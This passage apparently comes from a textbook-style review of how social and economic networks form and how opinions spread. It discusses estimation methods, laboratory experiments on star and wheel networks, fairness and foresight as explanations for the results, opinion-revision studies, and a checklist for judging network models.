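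For 2010, the model identified a core of about a fifth of the countries. Both core and peripheral countries traded with the core more than its share of countries would predict. The estimated payoffs were $b = 0.73$ and $c = 0.22$, with $a$ and $d$ fixed in advance at 2/3 and 1/3. Riedl and Smead conclude that the core exploits the periphery, because it earns more from peripheral countries than from other core countries. But this conclusion swaps $b$ and $c$. In the equation they fitted, a peripheral country gets 0.73 from the core, while the core gets only 0.22 from the periphery.

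Swapping the two back doesn't settle who exploits whom, because the network determines only the ratios $a/c$ and $b/d$, here about 3 and 2.2. Each ratio compares what one type earns from two kinds of partner, while exploitation is a comparison between types and depends on the values the researchers chose for $a$ and $d$. With $d = 1/3$, a peripheral country earns more than a core country does from the same kind of partner. If they had set $d$ to 0.2 instead, $b$ would have been 0.44 and the predicted network would be identical, but core countries would earn more than peripheral ones from either kind of partner. Data on prices or profits could settle the question.

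Riedl and Smead also used the payoffs estimated for one year to forecast how trade would be distributed between the two groups in the next. Over 30 pairs of years from 1994 to 2024, the average error was 4.8 per cent smaller than if they had assumed no change, and the forecast was more accurate in 17 of the pairs. The forecast also relied on the next year's group sizes, which they had estimated from the next year's network. When they predicted the group sizes as well, the forecast changes were unrelated to the actual ones. These results give modest support to the claim that payoffs drive world trade.

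The network of Florentine families, with 15 families and 20 ties, was close to random under the model, with neither type of family preferring either type of partner. This doesn't contradict the estimates for the Medici, since one family can stand between others without the city dividing into two types. But it shows how much the recovered payoff depends on the kind of payoff the researcher looks for.

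### Watching the same pairs over time

A friend's friend is often a friend too. This may be because people value shared contacts, for company or mutual trust, or because all three are alike in some way the researcher can't see, such as a love of chess. If people value shared contacts, briefly introducing two people can set off lasting changes in the network, but if they are simply alike, the effects should fade.

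Dano, Graham and Sbai Sassi (2026), in *Homophily and transitivity in dynamic network formation*, show how to separate the two by observing the same network several times. Their model allows transfers, so two people form a tie whenever it benefits them jointly, and whoever gains more can compensate the other. The tie between $i$ and $j$ exists in period $t$ exactly when

$$\alpha D_{ij,t-1} + \beta R_{ij,t-1} + A_{ij} \ge U_{ijt}.$$

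Here $D_{ij,t-1}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ had a tie in the previous period and 0 otherwise, and $R_{ij,t-1}$ is the number of contacts they shared then. $A_{ij}$ captures all lasting features of the pair, including how alike they are, and $U_{ijt}$ is a new random shock in each period. Because people respond to the previous period's network, the payoffs and shocks determine a single next network. This avoids multiple stable outcomes, but it means that nobody in the model thinks ahead.

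Dano and colleagues place no limits on $A_{ij}$, so any single network fits some set of values. With repeated observations, they can cancel $A_{ij}$ out. Suppose two researchers shared two co-authors in year 0 and none in years 1 and 2. They wrote together in exactly one of years 1 and 2, and not in years 0 or 3. Nothing else around them changed after year 1. Their compatibility, $A_{ij}$, was the same in both years, so it can't explain why they wrote together in one rather than the other, but the co-authors they shared just before year 1 can. Under the model's assumptions about the shocks, the odds of year 1 against year 2 are $e^{2\beta}$ to 1. If $\beta = 0$, the two years are equally likely, and if $\beta = 0.5$, year 1 is 2.7 times as likely.

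Few pairs qualify for this comparison, because the people around a pair must keep their own ties unchanged between the two middle periods, which is rare in a busy network. Dano and colleagues give an example with an initially random network in which the chance of finding usable cases approaches zero as the network grows, so adding people doesn't make the estimate reliable. In another example, where people who are too far apart never form ties, larger networks do help.

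The method also assumes that $A_{ij}$ stays constant. If two people become more alike because they are friends, part of their compatibility results from the tie. The estimate of $\alpha$, the advantage of already having a tie, could then include that part.

### Inferring ties from what people do

Researchers sometimes observe people's actions but not their ties. *Learning Quadratic Games on Networks* (2018) studies 182 households in an Indian village and treats each of 31 decisions about whether to have a particular facility as a game in which households gain by doing what their neighbours do. Under this model, households that often decide alike are likely to be friends. Judged against the friendships that households reported, the inferred network was about 11 per cent more accurate than one based on simple correlations. *Learning to Infer Structures of Network Games* (2022) applies similar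 reasoning to 48 villages and to Yelp users who rate businesses.

When there are many people and few observed actions, many networks fit about equally well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Graph Topology with Functional Priors via Bilevel Optimization*, choose among them with an assumption about what networks are good for. Their method looks for ties between people who act alike, and among such networks it favours those with high total welfare at the Nash equilibrium. In one version, a person who makes effort $y_i$ gets

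$$-\frac{y_i^2}{2} + y_i\Big(\sum_j S_{ij} f(y_j) + b_i\Big),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the strength of the tie to $j$, $f$ describes how much a neighbour's effort helps, and $b_i$ is the benefit of effort without neighbours. Total welfare here means the sum of everybody's effort.

To support the assumption, Zhang and colleagues randomly moved some of the ties in real networks and recalculated the extra effort that the ties generate. When they moved half the ties, this effort fell to 78 per cent of its original level in the karate club and to 89 per cent in a village in Malawi, but only to 98 per cent in a network of weaver birds. They conclude that networks made by people tend to maximise welfare.

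The test shows that these networks differ from random ones, which could happen for many reasons, such as a few very popular members. A network maximises welfare only if no change of ties raises it, but average welfare over random changes can fall even if some of them raise it. The assumption also conflicts with cases such as the star that Ola would abandon. Favouring welfare may still improve predictions when data are scarce, but a network found this way can't then be evidence that people's networks are efficient.

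### Persuasion or choice of friends

All the methods that infer ties from actions assume that friends act alike because they influence one another. But households with similar incomes would buy similar facilities even if their friends had no effect on them, and they might be friends because their incomes are similar. Riedl and Smead make the opposite assumption. The types in their model never change, so they attribute all similarity between linked blogs to the choice of whom to link to, even if some bloggers adopted the politics of the sites they read.

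The mistake can be large. Suppose strangers' stated opinions differ by 0.6 on average, and friends' by only 0.2. With the quadratic cost, if two people have a tie of weight $w$ and no other contacts, the gap between their stated opinions is $1/(1+2w)$ times the gap between their private opinions. A researcher who believes that friends once differed as much as strangers concludes that the gap shrank to a third, so $w = 1$. But if people befriend only those who already hold similar opinions, the gap may have been 0.2 from the start, in which case $w = 0$. Both explanations fit the survey perfectly, but only the first implies that introducing people with different views would bring them closer together. Under the second, they would not become friends.

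Observing both ties and opinions at two dates makes it possible to separate the two:

| Change between the surveys | Persuasion | Choice of friends |
|---|---|---|
| Friends who disagreed now agree | Expected | Not expected |
| Friends who disagreed have parted | Not expected | Expected |
| Strangers who agreed are now friends | Not expected | Expected |

The surveys must be close enough together to show the order of events. If they are a year apart, two people may meet, persuade each other and become friends in between, and the second survey would record only that they are friends who agree. Asking for private opinions separately from stated ones also helps, because someone who softens what she says to keep a friend hasn't necessarily changed her mind.

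Repeated surveys can't rule out a third explanation, that something outside the friendship changed both people. Two neighbours may both turn against a parking scheme because of the same article in the local newspaper. Comparing them with strangers on the same street who also read it would help. An outside event that changes ties without regard to opinions, such as an office move or a random assignment of study partners, is better still. People paired at random didn't choose each other, so if their opinions later converge more than those of comparable strangers, that is evidence of influence.

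In the Air Force Academy study, the researchers assigned cadets to squadrons but did not assign their friends, so the measured effect of a squadron combined the influence of peers with the choice of friends. Assigning study partners directly would isolate the influence. If the researchers then recorded each pair's abilities and views just before letting the cadets choose their own partners, they could see which differences people tolerate and estimate the value of a tie from those choices.

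## Testing the predictions with people

In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs instead of inferring them. They pay participants by a formula, let them choose ties or opinions, and compare the choices with the equilibrium. Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025) note in *Experimenting with Networks* that researchers can also control who knows what. But the setting is artificial, and often the groups are small and the stakes low. Control over payoffs is also incomplete, because participants may care about more than the money they earn, such as how their earnings compare with other people's. A failed prediction can therefore mean that people don't settle on equilibria, or that they do but have a different payoff function from the one researchers set.

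### Equal and unequal roles

In *It's all about Connections* (2003), Falk and Kosfeld tested Bala and Goyal's models, in which one person can make a tie without the other's consent. They put 160 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each round, everyone chose ties at the same time and then saw the whole network. Students earned 10 points for each person they could reach, counting themselves, and paid for every tie they made. Each group played five rounds, and each student played in three groups.

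| Benefits flow | Cost of a tie | Strict equilibrium | Networks in a strict equilibrium | Networks in any Nash equilibrium | Nash networks that lasted another round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One way | 5 | Wheel | 41% | 48% | 93% |
| One way | 15 | Wheel or no ties | 52% | 52% | 82% |
| One way | 25 | Wheel or no ties | 59% | 59% | 100% |
| Both ways | 5 | Star whose centre makes every tie | 0% | 31% | 42% |
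| Both ways | 15 | No ties | 0% | 9% | 11% |

The theory predicted behaviour well when benefits flowed one way. If each of four people picked one contact at random, only 6 of the 81 possible networks would be wheels. The share of groups in equilibrium rose from 13 per cent in the first round to 83 per cent in the last.

With two-way benefits, no group formed the predicted network. Much of this is because participants usually made exactly one tie, which they did in at least 73 per cent of their choices at every cost. When four people make one tie each, they can form a wheel, the network predicted for one-way benefits. With two-way benefits, three ties are enough to connect four people, so somebody has to make none and let the others pay. The predicted star is even more unequal, because the centre earns 25 points and the other three people earn 40 each.

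Most groups that reached an equilibrium with two-way benefits left it in the next round, so working out who should take which role isn't the only difficulty. The evidence for this is thinner than the table suggests, though, because the 11 per cent is one case out of nine. At a cost of 5, many people in these equilibria could also move their tie to someone else without losing anything, so some may have moved because they were indifferent.

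People can fail to reach an equilibrium network even after many rounds with the same partners. Goeree, Riedl and Ule (2007), in *In Search of Stars*, had groups of six play for 30 rounds. Benefits flowed both ways but fell with distance, from 16 points for a direct contact to 12 at two steps and 9 at three. Each tie cost its maker 24 points. The equilibria were a network with no ties and a star in which the five outer people make the ties, which gives the centre 80 points and the others 40. Seven groups whose members all had the same costs and benefits produced 210 networks, and none was an equilibrium. In the last five rounds, about three of the six members still changed their ties each round.

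### Roles that people will accept

Goeree and colleagues then gave one member of the group a different payoff. In some groups, that person was worth 32 points to a direct contact instead of 16. In others, that person paid only 7 points for a tie. The table shows how many networks were stars in the last five rounds, both when everybody knew who the special person was and when only that person knew.

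| Group of six | Stars, special person known | Stars, special person not announced |
|---|---|---|
| One high-value person | 75% | 83% |
| One low-cost person | 17% | 27% |
| One of each | 95% | 60% |
| All identical | 6% | – |

The payoffs suggest why a high-value person helps. Among identical people, whoever makes the first tie gives up 24 points to gain 16. A first tie to the high-value person brings an immediate net gain of 8 points, and each later tie to that person brings more, so the star can grow one tie at a time. The high-value person is also the obvious centre. The outer people end up with 56 points instead of 40, although the centre still gets 80.

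A low-cost person has both of these advantages too. She stands out, and she gains 9 points from her first tie, so she could build the whole star herself. That star also has the highest total payoff. But she would earn 45 while each of the others earned 64. The ratio of highest to lowest earnings is 1.42 in this star and 1.43 in the other, so overall inequality can't explain why this one rarely forms and the other does. The stars differ in who earns less, because the low-cost centre earns less than all five of the others, while each outer person in the other star earns less than only the centre.

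Paying the person at the centre should then help, and *Stars Need Benefits* (van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram, 2012) tested this. Participants chose their ties and how much to invest in something their contacts could also use, such as a programmer's code. Access to one unit was worth 50 points, a second added 30 and a third added 10. Each unit cost its producer between 22 and 29 points, and making a tie cost 20. The predicted network is a star in which the centre produces two units and everyone else makes a tie to the centre. In a group of four, the participant with the lowest production cost would earn 34 points at the centre, and the others would earn 60 each.

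In half of the groups, every incoming tie also brought its recipient a bonus of 12 points. The bonus raises the centre's earnings to 70 points but doesn't change the predicted network. Groups played 50 rounds. In the last ten rounds, about 75 per cent of the networks had the predicted shape in groups with the bonus, compared with about 20 per cent in groups without it. Eleven of the 14 groups with the bonus settled on a stable network, compared with three of the 13 without it.

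In groups of eight, the bonus also made the centre's position the best one, because seven incoming ties are worth 84 points. In most groups, several people competed for the position by investing heavily. Most of these groups settled on a star whose centre produced more than two units. If the centre produces four units instead of two, her earnings fall from 120 to 90, and everybody else's rise from 60 to 74. The published version, *Competition for Status Creates Superstars* (2020), attributes the extra production to competition for the position, and its control treatments provide evidence against kindness as the explanation.

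In Carrillo and Gaduh's *The Strategic Formation of Networks* (2012), groups of six people formed ties that both sides had to accept. Groups tended to reach a pairwise stable network when the payoffs allowed one, and when several existed they tended to choose the one with higher payoffs. When no network was stable, groups didn't settle, as the theory predicts, much like the four traders in Jackson and Watts's example who go round in a cycle. Of the experiments on ties, this one matches the theory most closely.

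### From ten people to fifty

Most real networks have more than four or six people. Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared groups of 10 and 50 in *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*. Participants could add or cut ties at any moment during a six-minute game, and the first minute didn't count toward their pay. They earned 10 points for each person they reached. A tie cost 20 points in groups of 10 and 100 points in groups of 50, to keep the incentives similar. Efficiency here means the group's total earnings divided by the highest possible total.

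| Benefits flow | Predicted network | Efficiency, 10 people | Efficiency, 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One way | Wheel | 91% | 37% |
| Both ways, fading with distance | Star | 88% | 81% |

The wheel gives everybody the same role, so the collapse in the large groups isn't a failure to agree on unequal roles. A wheel works only if everyone is in the right place. If one person in a wheel of 50 drops their tie, information no longer travels all the way round, and the total falls to 39 per cent of its maximum. In a wheel of 10 it falls to 46 per cent, but a mistake is much less likely. If each person is in place 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 10 are in place 82 per cent of the time and all 50 only 36 per cent. In a star of 50, the total falls by less than 5 per cent when an outer person leaves.

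Choi and colleagues also found that some participants made ties to whoever already had the most, which did harm in the large one-way groups. This habit is sensible with two-way benefits, because a popular person leads to many others, but it can be useless with one-way benefits, because the ties others make to a popular person bring that person no information to pass on.

The two-way result partly contradicts the earlier failures, since these participants were identical. The final networks were about five ties away from an exact star in groups of 10 and about 45 away in groups of 50, but they had the features that make a star efficient: few ties, short distances and a few very well-connected people. Judged only by whether the predicted network appeared, they would count as failures, although the participants earned most of the available money. The differences between small and large groups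 also appeared in groups of 100.

### Fairness, foresight or time

Most participants in these experiments responded to money. They made fewer ties when ties cost more, and in both Falk and Kosfeld's and Goeree and colleagues' data they were usually more likely to repeat a choice that had been a best response. But they often failed to agree on who should take the worse role. There are three competing explanations for this, each with some evidence.

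Falk and Kosfeld favour fairness as the explanation. They used a payoff function by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a person loses $\alpha$ points for each point by which the others are ahead of her on average. The centre of the star in their experiment earns 25, which is 15 less than the others, so the star is worth $25 - 15\alpha$ to her. If $\alpha$ is 1, that is 10, the same as everybody gets with no ties. In their data, people were more likely to change their ties after a round with unequal earnings, even allowing for whether their last choice had been a best response. The effect was about three times as strong with two-way benefits as with one-way benefits. Goeree and colleagues also found that ordinary group members reacted to being behind, except in groups whose only special member was the high-value person.

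Fairness doesn't explain every result. At a cost of 15 with two-way benefits, the empty network gives everyone the same 10 points, yet no group ever formed it. A wish to raise the group's total would account for this, and Goeree and colleagues found signs of such a wish. A dislike of inequality is also hard to tell apart from ambition. Someone who pays for a tie and sees another person paying nothing may drop her tie because she resents the gap or because she hopes to take the other person's position. Van Leeuwen and colleagues' participants did compete for a good position when one existed.

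Taking turns would satisfy both motives. Falk and Kosfeld describe the Maring people of New Guinea, whose clans held large pork feasts for their neighbours. The host clan bore a heavy burden, and everyone gained news, trade and marriages. The guests had a duty to host later, so although a model of a single feast would be an unfair star with the host at its centre, every clan had the same role over the full cycle.

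The second explanation is limited foresight. Jackson and Watts assume that people consider only the immediate effect of one change, and Carrillo and Gaduh found that most individual choices did raise the chooser's payoff at once. Choi and colleagues could explain most of their data by short-sighted best responses plus random mistakes. But pure short-sightedness doesn't explain all the results. In Goeree and colleagues' groups of identical people, a first tie loses money, yet no group was ever without ties. The centres who produced four units gave up 30 points a round, which makes sense only as a way to keep their position in later rounds. *Limited Farsightedness in Network Formation* (Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues, 2016) tested pure short-sightedness against full foresight and found that people were in between. Limited foresight doesn't explain why stars failed, though, because somebody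 with a little foresight should find it easier to accept an early loss.

The third explanation is that people had too little time. Falk and Kosfeld's groups had only five rounds together, and at a cost of 5 the two-way groups were still improving. But Goeree and colleagues' groups of identical players didn't settle in 30 rounds, and most of van Leeuwen and colleagues' groups without the bonus didn't settle in 50. The timing of moves may matter more than the number of rounds. When everyone chooses at once, two people who notice the same missing tie may both add it, or each may leave it to the other. This is less of a problem when people can move at any moment, because one acts first and the other sees it. Choi and colleagues attribute their better results in small groups to continuous play, but their costs and group sizes also differed from those of the earlier experiments. Isolating the effect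 of timing would require running the same game both ways.

Of the three, fairness has the most direct support, provided it includes wanting a decent share as well as disliking unequal payoffs. The successful treatments all changed the payoffs of particular roles or made it profitable to start with a particular person, and none improved participants' reasoning.

### How people revise an opinion

Someone who minimises the quadratic cost always moves part of the way towards a different view when she hears one. Starnini and colleagues report an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette in which participants stated an opinion and how confident they were, then could revise the opinion after seeing someone else's. Participants most often kept their original opinion, less often compromised, and least often copied the other person. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues found a similar mix, and their model successfully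 predicted how opinions changed.

Neither of the simple costs produces this mix. With absolute distances and only one other person's view, $r$, the cost is $|z - s| + w|z - r|$, so the best response is to keep one's own view if $w$ is below 1 and to copy the other if it is above 1. Compromise is never strictly better. The quadratic cost allows only compromise. The mix could arise because the population contains people with each type of cost, or because changing one's mind carries a small fixed cost that outweighs the benefit of slight adjustments.

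This also makes it risky to describe people by the average weight they keep on their first view. Suppose three of five people keep their opinion, one moves halfway and one copies. The average weight on the first view is 0.7, and a model that gives everybody this weight predicts the group's average response correctly but is wrong about all five people. It would also mispredict what happens next, because it predicts that the three who kept their opinions will drift, when they may never move.

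In Chacoma and Zanette's experiment, whether participants kept their opinion, compromised or copied the other person's depended on the difference in confidence, not on the distance between the opinions. This is evidence against bounded confidence, in which only distance matters. Balietti and colleagues' experiment on wealth redistribution suggests that distance does matter, because participants' views converged more when they felt close to the peer whose views they had read. Distance may work partly through how people see the other person, in which case a cut-off based only on opinions would be too simple.

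People seldom move away from views they dislike. Takács and colleagues showed participants opinions at various distances from their own, and participants moved towards those opinions more often than away from them. A follow-up found weak signs of repulsion, and only when strong disagreement coincided with an ideological difference. These results support keeping influence weights positive in models.

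Averaging fails more clearly in groups that already agree. Hobolt and colleagues invited people in the UK to discuss immigration by video call, either with like-minded people or in mixed groups. Opinions became more extreme after the like-minded discussions. If all members of a group have equal influence, averaging doesn't change the group's mean, so a wish to be close to others can't explain the shift. Exchanging arguments can explain it if each person hears new reasons for the side they already favour. An experiment by Mäs and Flache supports this explanation.

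*Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a statement by Friedkin and Bullo that the Friedkin–Johnsen model is the only one whose predictions about opinion change have been tested in a sustained series of experiments. That is a reason to take the model seriously, but it doesn't show that the model predicts best. In the guessing experiments that Mei and colleagues analysed, a median-based version was more accurate.

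### Why people listen, and to whom

The weight an opinion model gives to others' views could reflect a wish to be right or a wish to fit in. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, studied a case with a correct answer. Each group of eight faced an urn with six balls of one colour and four of the other. In each of 20 rounds, everybody guessed the majority colour and then saw a ball drawn from the urn. A correct guess could earn $20 and a wrong one $5. In one version members saw everyone's draws, and in another they also saw everyone's past guesses.

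The guesses added no information about the urn, since they could be based only on draws that everybody had already seen. A perfect reasoner would ignore them, and a careless one might be misled by counting the same evidence twice. Participants still guessed better when they could see one another's guesses. They relied on others mostly when the draws were nearly balanced, which is when people most easily miscount or misremember. Agranov and colleagues suggest that imitation let participants benefit from others' work in adding up the evidence.

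A fixed weight on other people's guesses can produce this pattern. Suppose someone counts each ball as 1 and each other person's guess as one half. If red leads by one ball but guesses of green outnumber guesses of red by three, she guesses green. If red leads by ten balls, the same guesses can't change her mind. Agranov and colleagues found that a noisy version of this weighted sum reproduced their main results. The finding supports the general form of averaging models but undermines the usual interpretation of the weights, because participants had no financial reason to agree with anyone.

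When the draws were private, seeing others' guesses also helped, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. People who copy others stop revealing what they have seen themselves, so extra members add little. A model that treats every stated opinion as independent evidence would overestimate how well large groups do.

People also choose whom to observe. In *Endogenous Network Formation in the Laboratory*, participants could pay to form ties that let them see what others were doing. They responded to changes in costs and information in the expected direction, but they formed more ties than the theory predicts and tended to conform instead of following their own information. A payoff function that included concern for one's standing in the group fitted better than a standard model in which people make random mistakes. The motives that make predictions about ties inaccurate may therefore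 also affect whom people listen to.

A person's contacts are not a fair sample of the group. People with many contacts appear in many others' circles, so the average contact has more contacts than the average person. *The friendship paradox* (2026) describes a way to test the consequences. In groups of 20, each participant's best choice depends on the average choice of all the others, but some participants see only their neighbours' choices. In another version, the payoff depends on the neighbours' average instead. If participants follow their neighbours equally closely in both versions, they are treating their neighbours as typical of the whole group. The researchers also used two payoff functions with the same best response to check whether people behave the same way under both, as the theory predicts.

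### A checklist for judging a model

1. **Are the permitted moves stated?** If the result depends on whether people move together or one at a time, the modeller needs evidence about the order in the case at hand.
2. **Is the outcome stable, and how firmly?** After checking the best responses, look for people who could change something at no loss, and work out what one mistake would do to everyone else. A wheel of 50 passes the first check and fails the last.
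3. **What happens when the costs change?** Vary each cost over a plausible range and see whether the prediction survives. Compare the payoffs of different roles as well, and ask whether anyone would willingly stay in the worst one. A bonus of 12 points per incoming tie didn't alter the predicted network, yet it raised the share of groups that formed it from about a fifth to about three quarters.
4. **Does the model predict cases that played no part in building it?** Good tests include new groups, other group sizes and changed payoffs. Members of one network influence one another, so 50 people in one network are closer to one observation than to 50. The rival should be a serious one, such as no change, random ties or the median rule, and the modeller should name it before seeing the results.
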